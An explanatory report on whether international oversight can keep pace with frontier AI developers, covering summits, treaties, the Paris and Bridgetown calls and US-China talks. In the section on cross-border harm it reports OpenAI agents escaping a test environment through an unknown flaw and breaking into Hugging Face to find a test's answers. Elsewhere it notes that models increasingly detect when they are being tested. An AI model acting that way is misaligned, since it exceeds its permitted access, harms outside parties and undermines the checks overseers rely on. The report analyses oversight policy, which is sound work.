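# Can international oversight of frontier AI work while private developers set the pace?

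## What would international oversight have to do, and who decides the pace now?

International oversight of frontier AI means arrangements among states to learn about or test the most capable AI systems, or to regulate or halt their development. A few private companies, mostly American and Chinese, build these systems and decide when to start the next one. Governments held their first summit on the risks at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, and they still disagree about how much authority, if any, an international body should have over this work. In 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, urged frontier companies to slow down because safeguards were falling behind, as Anthony Ohemeng-Boamah recounts in the Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI*.

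### The basic terms

General-purpose AI can do many kinds of task, such as writing, programming and analysing data, whereas older systems did one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis that more than 100 experts helped to produce, treats frontier AI as particularly capable general-purpose AI. Which models count as frontier changes over time, since last year's best model is ordinary this year. Here, the term also covers building the next models, because much of what a government would want to know about happens before anything goes on sale. Frontier developers are the companies that train these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States and DeepSeek in China.

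Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step of arithmetic. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-5, though it labels the estimate speculative. Compute matters to oversight because it needs chips, buildings and electricity, which an inspector can count more easily than lines of code.

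Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers it acquired in training. The developer cannot recall the model afterwards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that safeguards on these models are also relatively easy to remove.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop it. Bengio and colleagues use a slightly stricter definition, in which the system operates outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The likelihood of this is disputed. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds the scenarios only weakly plausible on present evidence, but recommends that public bodies keep watching for the abilities that would make them possible. Other risks also support the case for oversight.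 Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

### From sharing information to ordering a halt

International oversight could range from sharing information to having the power to shut AI systems down. Sharing information is the least demanding form. One example is the *International AI Safety Report*, which has advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations and makes no policy recommendations. Setting standards goes further, because states have to agree on matters such as what counts as a serious incident or which test results should trigger stronger safeguards. Most of what a United Nations advisory body proposed in 2024 falls into these two categories. According to the Mail & Guardian essay, its seven measures included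 a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, a standards exchange and a small office in the UN Secretariat, but fell well short of creating a world regulator.

Testing models requires access, which companies guard closely. Testing is most useful before public release, when a bad result can still change the decision to release. It is also getting harder to do well. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a test may miss a dangerous ability.

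To verify limits, states must first agree on one, such as a ceiling on the compute used in one training run, and each must be able to check whether the others keep it. Choosing what to limit is difficult because models trained with very different amounts of compute can perform about equally well. Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 standard tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from April 2026, scores 149.7, and Epoch AI's rough estimates imply that DeepSeek trained it with about a seventh of the compute. By those estimates, a ceiling set just below GPT-5's training compute would have allowed DeepSeek-V4-Pro eight months later.

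The strongest function is ordering a halt, which could mean suspending a system, cutting off access to it or isolating the infrastructure it runs on. Ohemeng-Boamah argues that governments must rehearse these emergency powers rather than just assume they work. This function also depends on all the weaker ones, because overseers would need information and test results to know which system to stop, and verification to know whether it had stopped.

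### Five tests of whether it works

International oversight works to the degree that it has five things: timely information, independent assessment, authority over the main developers, verification, and protection against those outside the rules.

Timely information means that governments learn of a new ability or danger while they can still act on it. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026 with access to data on training, compute and unreleased models. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at nearly twice its earlier rate, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic's published document for its Haiku 5.5 model had put the speed-up at 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher because it counted unreleased models. The difference is small, and well within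 METR's stated range of 1.3 to 3 times, but a ministry that relied on published documents would have been looking at an older generation of models. The *Singapore Consensus* includes among its research priorities secure ways to alert outside authorities when a company's internal use of AI crosses a regulatory threshold.

Independent assessment requires that someone other than the developer can examine the evidence and reach a conclusion. The same review also fell short here. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. Anthropic's reason, a fair one, was that the material could help other developers go faster. METR's staff had seen the evidence, so their assessment still had value. But METR concedes that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal, and a foreign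 government with only the published version would be in the same position.

A treaty's direct authority over the main developers depends on which governments sign it. In Epoch AI's data, the six models that have held first place longest since March 2023 all came from OpenAI or Anthropic, both American companies. If every African, Asian and Latin American government joined a treaty on frontier AI but the United States stayed out, the treaty would have no direct authority over either company. Its members could still set market-access conditions, which are rules a developer must meet before selling in their countries, but these would work only if the developer wanted the market enough to comply.

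US export rules forbid the sale of the most advanced chips to Chinese companies but do not stop them from using computing power remotely, as LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* points out. An inspector who counted every chip in China to verify how much computing power its developers use would therefore miss whatever they rent abroad.

The last test concerns people and states that never accepted the rules or that break them, and open-weight models make this test hard to pass. Epoch AI calculates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by four months on average. Individual comparisons can show a longer delay. The open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, took eight months to roughly match GPT-5. With either delay, if regulators require a company to block some dangerous use of its newest model, a criminal may be able to download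 a model of similar general ability within a year and remove its safeguards.

### How fast the companies move

GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for 352 days, from March 2023 until February 2024. Between then and June 2026, seventeen models held first place, for a median of about seven weeks each. Epoch AI counts any increase in score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error, so a stricter count would lengthen several of those leads. The top score has risen more steadily than the turnover suggests. Epoch AI estimates that it has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first models that work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering.

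Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. Not all of this is for frontier AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses, but most of the quarter's spending went on chips and server sites, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays figures from the Financial Times. Those figures also show that the combined free cash flow of Google, Meta and Amazon fell from $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $45.2 billion a year later. Companies in that position depend on lenders and shareholders, who might slow the build-out before any regulator does. On 29 October, Google's parent, Alphabet, lost nearly $500 billion of market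 value, The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* reports. At the end of October, the four companies' spending plans were still almost the same as in July.

A third measure is the length of task that a model can complete. METR times how long a human expert needs for each of a set of software tasks, then finds the length at which a model succeeds about half the time. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this length doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later and reached about twelve.

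Cotra herself does not take the twelve-hour estimate literally. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the lower end is barely above the older model's score. METR has few very long tasks, and the newest models complete nearly all of them. The problem persisted in November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, described the abilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure".

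A more basic objection is that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks badly overstate what AI does in real research. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than METR's trend would predict. Naam says little about Anthropic, which has not released comparably detailed data, and METR's review there found acceleration. But METR also warns that the index it used covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the gain. It seems safe to say that test performance is rising very quickly, and that nobody yet knows how much of the rise carries over into ordinary work.

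### How fast the law moves

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a political agreement in December 2023, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began in August 2026, 64 months after the proposal. If the leader in frontier AI changed every seven weeks, there would be about forty changes in that time.

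The technology changed before the Act was finished. OpenAI released GPT-4 nearly two years after the Commission published its proposal, which had no separate rules for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add them during the negotiations. Some of the delay was deliberate. The Act entered into force 40 months after the proposal, and the next 24 months were a phase-in to give companies and regulators time to prepare. The Act is also a slow example of regulation because it needed the agreement of the Parliament and a majority of 27 governments, whereas a president can sign an executive order in an afternoon.

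Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, has written extensively about this gap, which scholars call the pacing problem. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, a 2011 book he co-edited, he traced it to two causes. Laws tend to be written as if technology stood still, and the legislatures, agencies and courts that could revise them have become slower.

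Speed alone would not solve the dilemma that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980. Early in a technology's life, it is easy to change course, but nobody knows enough about the effects to say which course is right. By the time the effects are clear, people and businesses have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem, the "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act early may entrench rules that do not work, while those who wait for proof may leave society exposed. With frontier AI, both halves of Collingridge's dilemma seem to hold at once. Evidence on several of the most serious risks is thin, but at least 700 million people already use the leading systems every week, and data centres are under construction.

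Addressing one of the two problems also makes the other worse, because a legislature that hurries to keep pace will know less when it votes. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct later, which would favour rules with an expiry date. The same advice is a strong reason not to release the weights of a model whose dangers nobody has yet measured.

### Companies set the pace while states let them

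Governments still have leverage over the companies. Frontier developers depend on public research, energy and data infrastructure, government contracts and export permissions, as Ohemeng-Boamah points out, and governments influence all of these. The US ban on selling the most advanced chips to Chinese companies shows that a state can deny developers an essential input, although the ban leaves a gap for rented computing power. Holding back is also a policy choice. For example, a US executive order of June 2026 paired AI innovation with security and expressly rejected "overly burdensome regulation".

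Governments have very uneven leverage over developers. The United States has jurisdiction over the leading companies, while most countries are only their customers. Controlling chips also doesn't fully control the pace. METR is confident that faster growth in compute does not explain the acceleration at Anthropic, and it very tentatively attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to the company's use of AI in its own research. Cutting the chip supply would presumably still slow the work, because those AI systems run on chips too, but merely counting chips would not have alerted a government that the work had sped up.

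## Which international arrangements exist, and what can they require?

As of early December 2026, no international agreement lets anyone order a frontier developer to delay a model or admit inspectors to a training run. Most existing arrangements are voluntary, and the only treaty among them binds states rather than companies. The European Union's AI Act carries penalties for developers, but it is the law of one market, and the United States and China had no vote on it.

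### The summits and the network of institutes

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Further summits followed in Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026). The series has no charter, secretariat or fixed membership, so each host sets the agenda and each government decides each time whether to sign. In Paris, 60 countries and organisations, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not, according to ThePrint's *Sharpening divide over global governance of AI palpable* (2025). Britain objected that the text did too little about national security. The Paris statement, reproduced in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit*, describes the Bletchley and Seoul promises as "voluntary commitments".

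One lasting result of the summits is a network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments had set up to test advanced models and study their risks. The network launched in November 2024. Its ten founding members, which did not include China, were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the members dropped the word "safety" and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The institutes compare testing methods and run some tests jointly. The network itself has no right of access to any model, and each institute has only the access that its government or its agreements with developers provide.

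### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

At the Seoul summit, UN secretary-general António Guterres called for an international scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on how to govern it, according to Daily Tribune's *AI rules, safety, guardrails needed* (2024). The General Assembly created both in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise existing research in an annual report. Their mandate requires the report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and excludes military uses. The panel does not test models, and developers do not have to answer its questions. When its first thematic brief came out on 21 September 2026, Guterres encouraged experts from frontier companies and safety institutes to engage with it, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier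 AI Models by Finland* (2026).

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments that discusses the panel's findings. Its main strength is broad participation. According to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*, Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the first session, in July 2026, had never taken part in a debate on AI. Delegates also discussed whether neighbouring countries could share graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, but this is still a proposal.

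Countries without a frontier developer have something to contribute to the Dialogue. Vukosi Marivate, a panel member from the University of Pretoria, said that models perform markedly worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles. If so, Kenya's government may learn rather little from an English safety test about the model its citizens are using. But the Dialogue makes no binding decisions, and a government that discovers such a problem there still has to take it up with the company alone.

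### The Hiroshima framework and the Council of Europe convention

In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, agreed on guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, known as the Hiroshima process. Under the first principle, as published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, developers should identify, evaluate and mitigate risks before and after release, using internal and independent external tests. Since February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, has run a reporting framework in which companies describe publicly how they follow the code. Companies can decline to report, and they face no penalty for reporting vaguely. The framework is useful for comparing companies' accounts of themselves, but a ministry cannot learn from a general description of risk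 policies that a particular model in training has become dangerous.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty is called the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it on the first day. A state that signs is bound only once it also ratifies the treaty, which needs five ratifications to take effect.

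The convention is much stricter with governments than with companies. Each party must apply its rules to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other private actors, Article 3 lets the party either apply the same rules or address the risks through "other appropriate measures" and declare what these are. A country that ratified could therefore comply, within wide limits, whether it regulated its frontier developers strictly or lightly.

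Negotiators also narrowed the scope. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, provided these respect international law, and the convention does not cover national defence. It exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. For frontier AI this may be the biggest gap, since a developer can train a model and experiment with it for months before anyone outside hears of it. Parties must report to a conference of the parties on what they have done and settle disputes by negotiation, but the convention does not provide for fines or inspectors.

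### The Finnish-Norwegian call

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, issued a joint statement on 21 September 2026, just before the UN General Assembly's high-level week. The statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), contains three requests. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and enough access for qualified outside evaluators. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that every region has access to trusted evaluation. UN member states should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds.

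The leaders' call for mandatory testing is weaker than it sounds, because they address it to companies and do not promise to pass laws requiring it, although heads of government are unusually well placed to propose such laws. Their proposal for an international institution is more ambitious. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared it with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The comparison is generous, because the leaders ask states only to explore the idea, and the institution would bring governments together when a threshold is reached, without any stated power to stop a developer. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the leaders do not name a threshold.

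Press reports differ on how many signed. The Hindustan Times counts 22 leaders. The Finnish president's list also has 22 names, but they represent 20 countries and the European Commission, because both Finland's president and its prime minister signed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counts 21 countries and the Commission, based on the version the Dutch government published a day later. That count probably includes Finland twice, unless another leader joined overnight.

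The signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. But the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed at launch, Stanciuc reports, so neither government with direct authority over the leading developers supported the call. Britain and France had their own plans. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said he wanted to broker a global agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, in 2027. France held its meeting seven weeks later.

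### What developers and governments promised in Paris

President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November, in Paris and by video. The meeting produced Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Its signatories say it builds on the Finnish-Norwegian call and the Seoul commitments, and they accept that no state, company or international organisation can manage the risks alone. Its main novelty is that companies signed the same declaration as governments.

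The fullest account of the promises is in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Developers undertook to do the following:

- report publicly on their systems' capabilities, limitations and known risks;
- help qualified independent experts to evaluate the systems;
- set up ways to interrupt a system's operation;
- strengthen their internal oversight.

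Governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm. They also plan secure, confidential channels for whistleblowers to report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. Together with developers and researchers, they agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models that would draw on the network of institutes. Evaluators would focus particularly on cyberattacks, on nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical risks, and on loss of control. The signatories would publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format in a shared public repository. They also promised better early warning of serious incidents and will study whether to create a dedicated international mechanism to provide it.

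Important details are still missing. The developer sets up the means of interruption, but the reported commitments give no government the right to use it. The Élysée's announcement included no timetable or system of sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the declaration contains no shared limits on risk and that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that it lacks teeth. Without such limits, a company could publish an alarming test result and still release the model without breaking its commitments.

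Six countries signed at launch: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Stanciuc reports that ten companies also signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face (which runs a platform where developers share models), Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia (which makes video software). Some accounts mention seven companies, which is the number whose executives attended. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. Leaders from Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part, but their countries were not among the first signatories. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also attended. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said afterwards that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

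Two weeks later, Macron said in a video message to the Bridgetown summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the declaration, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. That is a much higher count than before. The number may have grown because the declaration was open to new signatories, but the higher count is Macron's own claim. He also argued that companies should have to agree to the principles to gain access to markets. That would be a considerable change, because a company that refused would lose customers. However, France cannot easily impose this condition alone, since it shares a single market with the rest of the EU, and Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* notes that no official EU representative was on the list of participants in Paris.

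### Bridgetown and a deadline of one year

The UN and Barbados hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* reports that Guterres asked member states to develop, "within the next year", a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, "backed by independent and credible oversight". In his remarks to reporters at the close, he described the hosts' call more modestly, as a request to begin discussions on such a framework. States could meet that request by holding discussions for a year without producing a framework.

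Guterres wants the framework to cover safety tests, common standards, independent checks on advanced models and cross-border reports of serious incidents, but he does not want identical rules everywhere. The organisers hoped to find common principles that each state could adapt and never planned a treaty or binding regulations, as Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi”* explains. Many states have little capacity to adapt such principles. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said that high-income countries have about 500 incident-response teams and low-income countries have six. Guterres has proposed a fund for AI capacity, with a first target of about $3 billion, but the closing declaration names no donors, Berliner Zeitung reports.

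Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, demanded that an AI company pay if its agent hacks a bank in Barbados, and that a government be able to switch off any AI it buys, as a condition of the purchase. Under the Paris Call, the developer would control the switch, but Mottley wants the customer to have one too. Barbados is a small customer, so it would presumably need many others to insist on the same clause.

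It is unclear which states will formally support the Bridgetown call. No state has publicly accepted its deadline, and Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026 and says he will recommend the subject to his successor, who will inherit the deadline.

### The United States and China

Direct talks between the US and Chinese governments could matter more than any of these declarations, because the two governments have legal authority over almost all of the leading developers. On 20 September, Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, agreed to set up a formal dialogue on AI with an "incident line" for communicating about safety incidents, according to Bessent's account in *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. Bessent also wanted to discuss which dangers to address first, such as uncontrollable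 agents or non-state hackers.

President Trump and President Xi Jinping met at the White House later that week. The White House announced that they had agreed on a channel for AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026) and that the two countries' AI dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. According to China's readout, Xi told Trump that the two sides could continue an AI dialogue and work together to prevent misuse (Stan, *'Always under human control'*, 2026).

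In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, and confirmed that they had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that a week later nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A hotline can work without published procedures, but if each side decides privately which incidents are serious, either can choose not to count an embarrassing accident as one.

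Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that, according to China's readout, Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Washington had not yet published its own account when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared, so the American version comes from what officials told the press.

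On 20 November, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", although in September he had been reluctant to add any. He gave no details of what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The same day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

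Together, the two governments' accounts support only the conclusion that they intend to keep talking about AI risks and that both favour human control in general terms. The guardrails, the rule on military operations and most of the detail about the incident channel come from American officials. Xi's sentence about human control is compatible with Bessent's military rule but much broader, and it commits nobody to anything specific.

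The US and China are still competing despite the talks. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The restriction narrows a gap in American export rules, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected to it. Trump and Xi may meet for a fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in December, which would give them an early opportunity to say what the guardrails are.

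### How the arrangements do on the five tests

The US-China channel is the most promising source of timely information, since most frontier models come from those two countries. However, it would cover only incidents, not dangerous abilities that have yet to cause one. The UN panel's annual report is too slow for a field whose leader changes several times a year.

The existing arrangements do best at independent assessment. The network has public institutes with technical staff, and OpenAI and Anthropic have promised in Paris to let qualified outsiders evaluate their systems. Neither arrangement settles how much an evaluator may see or publish, and redactions have already limited what METR could publish about Anthropic.

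None of the arrangements gives an international body authority over the main developers. Macron's market-access condition would provide some indirect authority if the EU adopted it and the companies cared enough about European customers. The Council of Europe convention could help if the United States ratified it and chose to apply the full rules to private companies, but both would be large steps.

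Verification fails because states have not yet agreed on a limit to verify. The institution suggested in the Finnish-Norwegian call would "enable verification", but it has not been created.

Existing arrangements also offer almost no protection against those outside the rules. Bessent has listed non-state hackers as a subject for the US-China talks. Hugging Face's signature on the Paris Call could also help, because many people download open-weight models from its platform. But Hugging Face cannot control the copies people already have, and DeepSeek has not signed the Paris Call.

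| Arrangement | Members | Duties | Means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits, 2023–2026 | No fixed membership; governments choose whether to sign each statement | Political declarations and voluntary company commitments | None |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Ten founding members, including the US, UK and EU; not China | Compare testing methods and run joint tests | None; access depends on each institute |
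| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | 40 experts on the panel; all UN members may join the Dialogue | Annual research summary and annual discussion | None |
| G7 Hiroshima framework | G7 governments; companies that choose to report | Public reports on how companies manage risk | Publicity only |
| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify, in Europe and beyond | Protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law; flexible rules for private actors | Reports to a conference of the parties; disputes go to negotiation |
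| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | Requests for testing, shared standards and a possible new institution | None |
| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies at launch; Macron later claimed 18 leaders and 11 AI leaders | Outside evaluation, incident warnings, means of interruption, clearer liability | None; Macron proposes a market-access condition |
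| Bridgetown call | Issued by the UN and Barbados to all UN members | Develop a risk management framework within a year | None |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | United States and China | Continue talks; warn each other of serious incidents, by the US account | No public procedure |

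## Why do supporters say national rules and company restraint are not enough?

Supporters of international oversight make three arguments. AI can cause harm across borders, but a regulator's authority usually ends at its country's border. A developer that dislikes one country's rules can move to another. And no company or country can safely slow down alone, because its rivals would overtake it. The supporters include the heads of two companies that would have to comply, OpenAI and Anthropic, who on 23 September 2026 asked the UN Security Council for common international standards.

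### Harm crosses borders, but regulators do not

The September briefing was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, spoke first. He told ambassadors that they faced a threat that crosses borders and "that none can contain alone", as quoted in The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*.

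Bengio pointed to the behaviour of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, where they performed about 17,600 actions over five days. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports OpenAI's explanation that the agents were trying to pass a test of hacking ability, used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, and concluded that Hugging Face might have the answers.

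Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York, so this was not a clear case of one country's AI harming another country. But the agents chose their target for what it might store, apparently without regard to its location. If the answers had been on a server in Helsinki, no Finnish regulator could have inspected OpenAI's test environment beforehand, although the Finnish police could have investigated the break-in afterwards.

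Even a competent national regulator may do too little to protect people in other countries. Suppose a safeguard would cost an American developer $10 million and prevent $4 million of expected damage in the United States and $20 million elsewhere. A US regulator that counted only American interests would not require it, although it would prevent $24 million of expected damage worldwide. Economists call the damage abroad an externality, and it gives other countries a reason to want a say in the rules.

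Biological weapons are a stronger example than hacking, because an engineered disease could spread to countries that had never used the model. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the Council for agreements banning the use of AI to develop such weapons, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). He also wanted common testing standards, better evaluation and verification, and international reporting of serious incidents. Sam Altman of OpenAI similarly asked for standards that would let countries compare evidence and verify compliance, and for secure channels between governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts, according to Stanciuc's *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (2026).

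These requests would mostly improve information and testing. Bengio called for licensing of frontier AI, a much stronger measure because an authority that grants licences can also refuse them. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, had already asked for international red lines on what AI may do. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) reports that he directed the request to countries that host AI development or belong to its supply chains. That was sensible, because those countries have authority over the laboratories and the chips.

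Cross-border harm doesn't always require a new institution. Police forces already cooperate on hacking, for example, but they mostly act once there is a crime to investigate, which would be too late for an engineered disease.

### Developers could move

Companies in other industries do respond to strict rules by going elsewhere. Many shipowners register their vessels in Panama or Liberia while living and doing business in other countries. Factories are harder to move, but strict rules seem to have pushed some production abroad. In a 2008 study of American trade with Canada and Mexico, the economists Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor found that net imports grew more in industries whose pollution-control costs had risen more, although the rules explained only a modest part of the growth in trade.

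A frontier developer could keep its offices in a country with strict rules and train its models in a country with lax ones. It cannot move a data centre, and its researchers may not want to emigrate, but it can train a model in any data centre with enough suitable chips. Chinese companies already rent computing power abroad. A law that covered the company wherever it trained would still apply, unless the company moved its headquarters too.

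A company can also influence legislators just by threatening to leave. In May 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, Altman said OpenAI would stop operating in Europe if it could not comply. He withdrew the threat within days, and the final Act did include duties for general-purpose models.

The argument that developers could move abroad to avoid safety rules is the weakest of the three. There is no well-known case of a frontier developer doing so, though few countries have had rules strict enough to give one a reason to move. A country can also set conditions for selling in its market, which would apply to a developer that has moved but still wants customers there. But those conditions would not cover a developer that uses a powerful model only for its own research. The country where the developer works would have to regulate that use, and a lax country might not.

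### More than a thousand employees ask for a way to slow down

*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published in July 2026 by employees of the leading AI companies, warns that AI may soon automate AI research and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. It says society may need to buy time, but "each company—and country" is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, but it doesn't ask anyone to pause.

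One version of the letter lists 1,171 signatories, and press reports soon put the number above 1,200. They include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. akrolsmir's copy of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) shows 1,134 signatories as of 28 July. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Only 18 came from elsewhere, so the letter provides very little evidence of what Chinese developers would accept. Nearly a quarter of the signatories withheld their names.

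Some signatories doubt that pacing would work. Danny Sawyer of Google calls it extremely difficult and says it could do more harm than good, The Decoder reports. He signed because he thinks planning ahead is better than panicking in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI does not know what form the tools should take and hopes they will not become excessive. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, would like companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the US government gets involved.

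The signatures therefore show broad support for developing the tools, but much less agreement that anyone should use them. OpenAI's endorsement is similarly cautious. In a statement quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the company says AI development may one day accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it.

Other signatories are far more alarmed. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, describes a "deadly race" that no actor is willing to stop unilaterally. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that developers' motives include the desire to make a lot of money and the thought that "If we don't do it, somebody else will", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

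### The race as a two-player game

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a problem in game theory. Each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but if both do so, they end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

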